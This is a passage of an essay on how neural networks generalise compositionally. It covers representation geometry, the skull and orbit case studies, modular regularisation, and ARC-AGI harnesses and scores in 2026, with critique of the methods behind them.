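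The study covered only four designs: a standard transformer, one that applies the same layer repeatedly, one with an added component for relations, and one with modules. Four designs on two benchmarks make eight pairs, and a correlation of 0.94 among eight points would have a p-value of about 0.0005. The reported p-value is below one in a million, which would require at least 14 points under the usual test. Some points therefore presumably come from the same design on the same benchmark, and these add little evidence about how well the index would work on a fifth design. The index could still be useful because engineers can calculate it without answers to out-of-distribution questions.

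### Sums of parts at right angles

The two-combination theorem showed that a classifier can learn from few combinations if a network's representations are sums of parts. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove a result in the other direction, about what the representations must be like if a classifier generalises.

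An image network, which stays fixed, turns each picture into a vector. A linear readout then learns to name the picture's attributes from some of the possible combinations. The proof requires three conditions:

1. Divisibility: for every combination of attributes, some vector makes the readout give that combination as its answer.
2. Transferability: a readout trained on any valid set of combinations names the attributes of all the others correctly.
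3. Stability: readouts trained on different valid sets give the same probabilities for the same picture.

If there are k attributes with two values each, one version of the theorem counts every set of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations as valid, which is just over half of them. Another uses sets of only k + 1, made up of one starting combination and k others that each change one attribute. In both versions, the vector for a picture must be a sum of one part for each attribute:

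z = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k

The change in z from switching one attribute must also be at right angles to the change from switching any other.

A small example shows why sums alone aren't enough. The table gives two possible codes for four pictures:

| Code | Red square | Blue square | Red circle | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right angles | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Slanted | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | (4, 2) |

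Both codes add a vector for colour to a vector for shape. Changing red to blue adds (2, 0) in both codes, and changing a square to a circle adds (0, 2) in the first and (2, 2) in the second. The proof uses the fact that gradient descent on the usual classification loss approaches the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. When a network trains on any three pictures in the first code, the boundary it approaches between red and blue is halfway along the first coordinate, at 1, so the fourth picture falls on the correct side.

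With the slanted code, success depends on which picture is missing. Without the blue circle, the boundary is where the first coordinate minus the second equals 1. The blue circle scores 4 − 2 = 2, so the readout correctly classifies it as blue. Without the red circle, the boundary is again at 1 on the first coordinate. The red circle's first coordinate is 2, so the readout wrongly classifies it as blue.

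Uselis and colleagues then measured how close CLIP, Google's similar model SigLIP and the DINO family come to this arrangement. After removing information unrelated to the attributes, sums of parts gave an R² of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The average cosine between the directions of change for different attributes was 0.09 to 0.12, close to 0, which would be a right angle. It was 0.32 in a network with random weights, so training seems to have brought the directions closer to right angles. Models with a higher R² also named attributes more accurately in unseen combinations.

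The models meet the requirements only partly, which doesn't contradict the theorem, because they don't generalise perfectly either. Stability is a very strong condition because it requires identical probabilities, not just the same answers. The proof also covers only attributes with two values and a linear readout. A model that transfers well from most training sets, or has a more complex readout, could have a different geometry.

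The theorem also doesn't cover how parts relate to each other. A list of only the attributes present would be the same for a photograph of a cat on a person and one of a person on a cat. Smolensky designed his tensor products to solve this problem.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network can perform well without being orderly inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so a single picture shows everything the network does. The researchers could also draw each neuron's output as a picture to see how the network built up the image.

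The first network draws a skull, though nobody set out to make one. It came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones to mutate further. The network's neurons had a left–right symmetry from the early layers, and some corresponded to features such as the eyes or mouth. Changing one weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink.

The researchers then took a network with the same layout, set its weights randomly, and trained it by gradient descent to copy the picture. Its output looked identical, but its neurons formed an irregular patchwork that became symmetrical only in the last layer. Changing a single weight distorted the skull. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one idea, such as the skull's symmetry, in several unconnected places, and entangled because changing one feature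 disturbs others.

They suspect that large models have the same problem. One of their examples is GPT-3, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but answered 10 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Newer models may no longer make such mistakes even if their internals are still fractured, so the hypothesis is hard to test from their answers.

The skull networks prove that the same behaviour can have very different causes, but they are weak evidence about how common the problem is in language models. The second network had to reproduce only one picture and was trained on every pixel, so its training did not reward it for learning the symmetry. Li and Webb found that a network trained on a narrow task can fail to develop abstract variables, and that more varied data can produce them. The comparison between the skull networks is also weak evidence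 about generalisation, because no pixels were held out for testing.

### Orbits without gravity

A prediction task can also have more than one good solution. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

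m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

The researchers then trained the network a little further, this time to predict forces. If it already represented the masses and distances and used them as Newton did, it should have learned this easily. Its predictions were poor. A program that searched for a formula to match them found a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The program found Newton's law every time when it was given the predictions of a comparison model that had received the true masses and positions.

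This method is called an inductive bias probe. It tests what a network readily learns next, so it avoids the main weakness of a linear probe. Vafa and colleagues also applied it to networks trained on the board game Othello. When these networks learned to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, they often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. The original training had required only legal moves, so the networks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as alike.

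Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to how the input represented positions. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with an unrelated code for each bin, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't calculate gravity. The researchers instead used ordinary coordinates, and added noise to past positions in training so that the network learned to recover from its own errors. They then varied how many past positions it could use.

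The table shows the R² of linear probes trained to recover two kinds of quantity from the activations. Newton's approach needs the force, whereas Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses.

| Past positions | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With only two positions, the network needs something close to

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

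where Δt is the time between observations. The acceleration comes from gravity, so the network has to work out the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue along it. The networks with longer histories predicted orbits more accurately, so the ellipse was the better solution to the training task.

Training on more orbits of the same kind would not have steered the network towards Newton's law, just as training on more CoinRun levels with the coin at the end would not have taught the agent to look for the coin. Liu and colleagues introduced a preference for the law by restricting the network's memory. They expect a network that represents forces to cope better with radically new situations, but they compared networks only on ordinary orbits. The comparison also relies on linear probes, so it doesn't show that their networks would pass the test the original one failed.

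### Noise and separate connections

Training can also give a network a preference for modularity by penalising disordered connections. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (December 2025) trained networks to compute four separate functions of four inputs. Ordinary training mixed the inputs in the early layers and separated them again later. When the researchers added noise that grew with each neuron's activity, the connections divided into four groups, one for each function.

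Noise has this effect because unnecessary mixing relies on exact cancellation. To compute a function of x₁, a mixed network may add something that depends on x₂ in one place and subtract it in another. If both are noisy, they no longer cancel and the error grows. The researchers got the same result without noise by adding a penalty to the training loss:

sum of (outgoing weight)² × (activity of the neuron)²

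The penalty is largest for active neurons with strong outgoing connections. Neither constant-size noise nor the usual penalty on weights alone separated the functions.

Finding the modules required a lot of data. If learning one function takes m examples, the paper estimates that discovering D separate functions takes roughly D × m^D. With m = 10 and D = 4, that is 40,000 examples, while a learner given the separation in advance would need about 10. Training with the penalty therefore produces modules but loses much of the data saving that makes them attractive.

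The paper tested new combinations on a different kind of network, the one that learned the bell-shaped surface using a separate block for each input. It was trained only on points whose coordinates were both positive or both negative, but did almost as well in the other two quadrants, where fully connected networks did much worse. The researchers had built those blocks in, so the test does not show that modules produced by noise generalise in the same way. Even with the built-in blocks, in two or three runs out of 20 the network learned another function that fitted the training quadrants and was wrong in the others.

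### Symbols or something else

For ABA patterns, Llama3 appears to do much of what a symbolic program would. It assigns roles to words, operates on those roles, and then looks up the word that fills the required role. Unlike a program's variables, its roles retain some information about the words that fill them. Whether they count as symbols depends partly on the definition. They do if a symbol only has to keep its role across different words and control the answer, but not if it must be completely independent of content. This fits the middle position that Millière and Buckner describe between the two halves of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma.

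Some of the other networks work differently. An image model can recognise new combinations using approximate sums, without any step like looking up a variable. The orbit networks represented an ellipse or a force depending on how much of the past they could use. Networks seem to learn whatever solves their training task, and that solution is symbolic only when the data or design makes the alternatives less useful.

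As with the two speakers of Evans's toy language, ordinary test scores can't show which solution a network has found, but a better-chosen test sometimes can. When Li and Webb swapped the roles of the words, networks trained on 100 words with fixed roles failed, but those trained on 10,000 succeeded. The skull networks are a harder case because their outputs match for every possible input, so no such test can distinguish them. The difference between them matters only if someone wants to change them, for example by training both to draw a second face, which would show whether the orderly one learns faster.

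## Can a general model write the structure itself when it meets a new task?

Designers can build structure into a network, or training can produce it. A network can also write the structure it needs for a task as a program or notes. The parts and the rules for combining them then exist as text outside the network, which stays monolithic and keeps the same parameters.

A language model can't do this alone, because it only turns text into more text. It needs a harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. The harness feeds selected earlier text back into the model, runs the code the model writes, passes the model's chosen action to a game or computer, and returns the result.

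### Grid puzzles and unexplained games

The best-known tests of this ability are the ARC-AGI series, which François Chollet began in 2019. Every task has its own rule, so a solver can't succeed by remembering rules from other tasks. In the first two versions, a solver sees two to six pairs of coloured grids, each pair showing a grid before and after a change, and has to make the same change to a new grid. The rules rely only on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as movement and counting. According to *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026), most tasks in ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, combine at least two rules. ARC-AGI-2 therefore tests composition as well as novelty.

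In an invented example, each "before" grid contains several shapes, and the "after" grid keeps only the largest one, in the colour of the smallest. A program for this could be

answer = recolour(largest(shapes), colour(smallest(shapes)))

Each function in the program could be used in many other tasks. An agent can run the program on the example pairs and reject it if any cell is wrong. A wrong program can still pass, though. If the largest shape was also the leftmost one in every example, a program that picks the leftmost shape would pass as well as one that picks the largest.

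ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with games. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a player receives a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions at each step. The player isn't told which cells form an object, what the actions do or how to win. To take a made-up example, one action might move a white square upwards, crossing a yellow tile might change a symbol in the corner, and a gate might open only when that symbol matches the one drawn on it. The player has to discover all this by trying things.

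The score compares the player's number of actions on each level with a baseline from people who were also seeing the game for the first time. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the baseline, so a player who wins after many random moves still loses points. The baseline is demanding. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

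Anyone can play the 25 public games, which are meant to be easier than the rest. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, keeps the others hidden. It uses a "semi-private" set to test commercial models and a fully private set for competitions, where systems run offline.

### From 0.5% to 100%

The table shows how commercial models did in ARC Prize's tests. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

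| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The early failures were partly failures of composition. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* (2026) describes ARC Prize's study of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. In some attempts, a model noticed what one action did but didn't fit it into a rule for the whole game. In others, it mistook the game for a familiar one or finished a level without learning anything that helped on the next.

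The December scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports the results of the year's competitions, announced on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen's system got 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, compared with 24% for the 2025 winner. The company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

### Writing a game's rules as a program

Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, has a language model treat each game as a physicist might treat an unfamiliar system:

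1. The model turns the grid of colours into objects with properties, such as a white square at row 10, column 4, and a closed gate.
2. It writes the rules as a program, which takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. One rule might be that action 1 moves the white square up a row unless a grey cell is in the way.
3. It tests the program against the recorded history of the game. If a prediction doesn't match what happened, the model revises the rules or its list of objects.
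4. It plans inside the program, then carries out the plan in the real game and revises both if the game does something unexpected.

Planning this way saves many actions. With four possible actions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences of ten actions. A computer can try them all inside the program without taking any action that counts towards the score.

The history can rule out programs, but it can't confirm that one is correct. If the only gate so far was blue and opened when the symbol was blue, the rule might be "blue opens gates" or "matching colours open gates". The CoinRun agent faced the same ambiguity when the coin was always at the end of the level. It had to learn from whatever its training levels contained, whereas a model that has written down both rules can look for a red gate to find out which is correct.

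Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are somewhat inflated because the team reran any game that scored below 80, with a stronger model or more reasoning effort, and kept the higher score. Suppose each attempt at a game scores 60 or 100 with equal probability. The average is 80, but this rule would raise it to 90 even if the second attempt used the same model and effort.

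### Agents with files

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system for both competitions, built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available Chinese model. For a grid task, several agents independently write programs to transform the grid, and each tests its program in its own workspace. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers. A mistaken idea in one workspace can't spread to the others before the refiner sees it.

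In a game, each agent tries a short batch of actions to test a guess about the rules. It then records the outcome in files that hold confirmed rules, guesses it has ruled out and scripts it can reuse. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long game it eventually loses sight of the early moves, but the files remain. Without the record of failed guesses, an agent might test the same wrong idea twice.

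The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the competitions' public leaderboards, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the winners' scores on private tasks. To fit a model with 176 billion parameters on the permitted hardware, Frieder removed some of its experts and stored the rest at lower precision. He credits the result to many such choices together, so we can't tell from the overall scores how much the programs and files contributed.

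### Memory, programs and the model

GPT-5.6 Sol offers a better comparison, because several teams ran it on the same 25 public games.

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| The same games with OpenAI's two memory settings | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |
| A coding agent that checks its program against past observations | about 99% |

The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It could still see its past moves and brief notes, but the harness deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most 42 screens. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, without adding new tools or advice about games. The score almost tripled, and the model wrote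 a sixth as much text.

According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts changes to the harness that use general-purpose settings available to every customer, as long as developers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledges that models tested with different settings may not be strictly comparable. A harness tailored to particular games is not general-purpose, and its results can vary widely between games. Noqta, a technology blog, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another with a harness designed around specific public games.

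In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits the harness for GPT-6 Astra's results. The gap between the two harnesses is certainly large. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scores 38.6% with the standard harness and 98.4% with the provider adapter at medium reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, so more reasoning apparently made up for some of the memory missing from the standard harness.

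But the headline is only half right, because the model and the harness both mattered a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same kind of memory in OpenAI's experiment and scored 38.3%, on games that were supposed to be easier. With the standard harness, changing the model from Sol to Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%. A poor memory could also make an able model look far less able than it was.

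It is less clear how much the model gains from having to write a program. The fullest test is by Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models …?*. He compared four versions of one coding agent:

1. The first describes the game's rules in words.
2. The second must also maintain them as a program.
3. The third gets regular prompts to simplify the program by replacing special cases with general rules.
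4. The fourth must also reproduce every past observation exactly, and receives tools for checking this.

Each version played the 25 public games with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort. The fourth version always came first, though sometimes narrowly, and used much more computation. Requiring a program did not reliably help by itself. With GPT-5.5, the agent that used words did better than the one that had to maintain a program. Stronger models and more reasoning effort often mattered more than the choice of version.

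With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the version that used words finished every level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. This is good evidence that designers don't have to make a strong model use a program, at least for these games. However, all four versions could write and run Python at any time, so the model may still have used programs. Each combination of version, model and effort played each game only once, so small differences between versions could be luck.

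Models write a lot of code when they have the choice. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that its agent wrote 734 scripts for the 25 public games, about 29 per game. ARC Prize found that Astra described game mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state of a game and planning moves. Schema's designers ask for something close to this in their first two steps, but Astra did it with harnesses that provided memory and did not instruct it to write a program.

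### Program search without a network

How far can programs get without a neural network to write them? Case and Danger built AlexNot to find out. It searches for the program that best compresses a task's examples, which roughly means making the following total as small as possible:

length of the program + size of its errors

In the earlier example, a program that lists every cell of every answer makes no errors but is very long. A program that does nothing is short but gets many cells wrong. The recolouring program has a low total because it is short and makes no errors. AlexNot starts with candidate programs, changes the promising ones and repeats the process. Hand-written pattern-matchers for basic ideas, such as those behind the puzzles, guide this search.

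They can't simply try everything. With 50 functions, there are already more than six million chains of four, and real programs can also branch.

AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks at $0.000035 per task. The winning system in the 2025 competition, a neural network, cost about $0.20 per task, more than 5,000 times as much. Case and Danger call AlexNot's score comparable to those of that year's top three systems, but those systems were tested on private tasks, while developers can study the public ones as they build a system.

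They then combined AlexNot with that 2025 winner, NVARC, and the pair scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which uses hidden tasks. The earlier scores come from different tasks, so subtracting one of them from this score wouldn't isolate AlexNot's contribution. Combining models can also lower the score. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), NVARC shared the available time with a newer language model, and the pair scored 40.28%, compared with 44.03% for the language model alone. AlexNot has an advantage here because it needs less than five minutes for all 240 hidden tasks, which leaves most of the time for the other model.

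Both AlexNot and Frieder's agents search for programs, so the large gap between their scores suggests that a good source of guesses matters as much as the programs themselves. Training on vast amounts of code has taught a language model which programs are plausible. AlexNot relies on hand-written pattern-matchers and uses far less computing power.

### Practice on similar puzzles

Developers may have trained their models on puzzles like these. OpenAI had already trained o3 on the public training tasks from the first ARC-AGI test when the model scored 75.7% on that test in December 2024, against 5% for GPT-4o, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on the 2025 competition, warns of new forms of contamination.

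The public games are the ones a model is most likely to have trained on. Rodionov notes that GPT-5.6 Sol was released after these games and that he didn't test his agents on hidden ones, so he claims only that his agents have mastered the public set. As with Humanity's First Exam, keeping the other games secret can't stop a developer from generating thousands of similar ones for training.

Two results from ARC-AGI-2 suggest that narrow practice can help, but not always. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A network that small can't have much general knowledge, so most of its score presumably came from practice on puzzles. But *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes a language model with eight billion parameters that trained on up to 10,000 puzzle programs. It then wrote 120 programs for 15 new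 tasks, and none reproduced the examples.

Training on similar games can't by itself explain the differences between harnesses, because the model's parameters were the same in each. It could explain why recent models use a harness so well. Frieder's system, for instance, included some weights trained by reinforcement learning, though he did not train any on the test games. Such training probably explains a substantial part of the rise since March, though outsiders can't measure how much.

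### A hybrid or a larger network

Advocates of hybrid systems can fairly cite these results as support, because the successful agents write their rules as explicit text or code, which lets them test the rules, correct them and apply them to new values. Marcus already counts language models that write and run code as hybrids. Case and Danger make a similar argument for combining neural and symbolic methods, and say they don't want a return to purely symbolic AI.

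Advocates of scale also have a good argument, because the same general model wrote different rules for each game without being given a list of objects or rules. Using a better model often improved results more than adding Rodionov's extra requirements did. Tufa Labs, which also won a prize midway through the competition, used a light harness in which the model writes code. The team credits better base models and says hand-crafted tools made its results worse, according to an ARC Prize announcement. This fits Sutton's advice to build in only methods for discovering structure.

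The two sides are partly answering different questions. Explicit structure helped, as the hybrid side predicted, and a general network could supply it, as the other side predicted. The results fit less well with the stronger versions of either view. The models did well without a designer writing the rules for each domain. But the agents that checked a program against past observations came first in all of Rodionov's main comparisons, which is hard to explain if a larger network makes explicit rules unnecessary.

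### What the program can be checked against

Computer-checked proofs are a second case in which the result depends on explicit parts outside the network. A proof in Lean consists of definitions and lemmas, which are smaller results that later steps can use by name. Once Lean has accepted a lemma about all whole numbers, a model can apply it to any whole number without proving it again. Lean also checks that every use meets the lemma's conditions, so the parts fit together even if the network that wrote them is unreliable. This is a much stronger guarantee than a game program gets from its history, which covers only the moves someone has made. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team attributes both success in its games and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude to the same abilities, including planning and memory. A checker still can't verify that the theorem is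 the one people meant to prove, so somebody has to read the statement.

An ARC-AGI grid comes divided into cells with exact colours, so a program can be checked by comparing its prediction with the next screen. Everyday tasks often lack such a check. The picture of coffee mugs in Humanity's First Exam, for example, isn't divided into cells. If a model overlooks the steam above one mug, a program that counts the mugs without steam will still run normally but return the wrong number.
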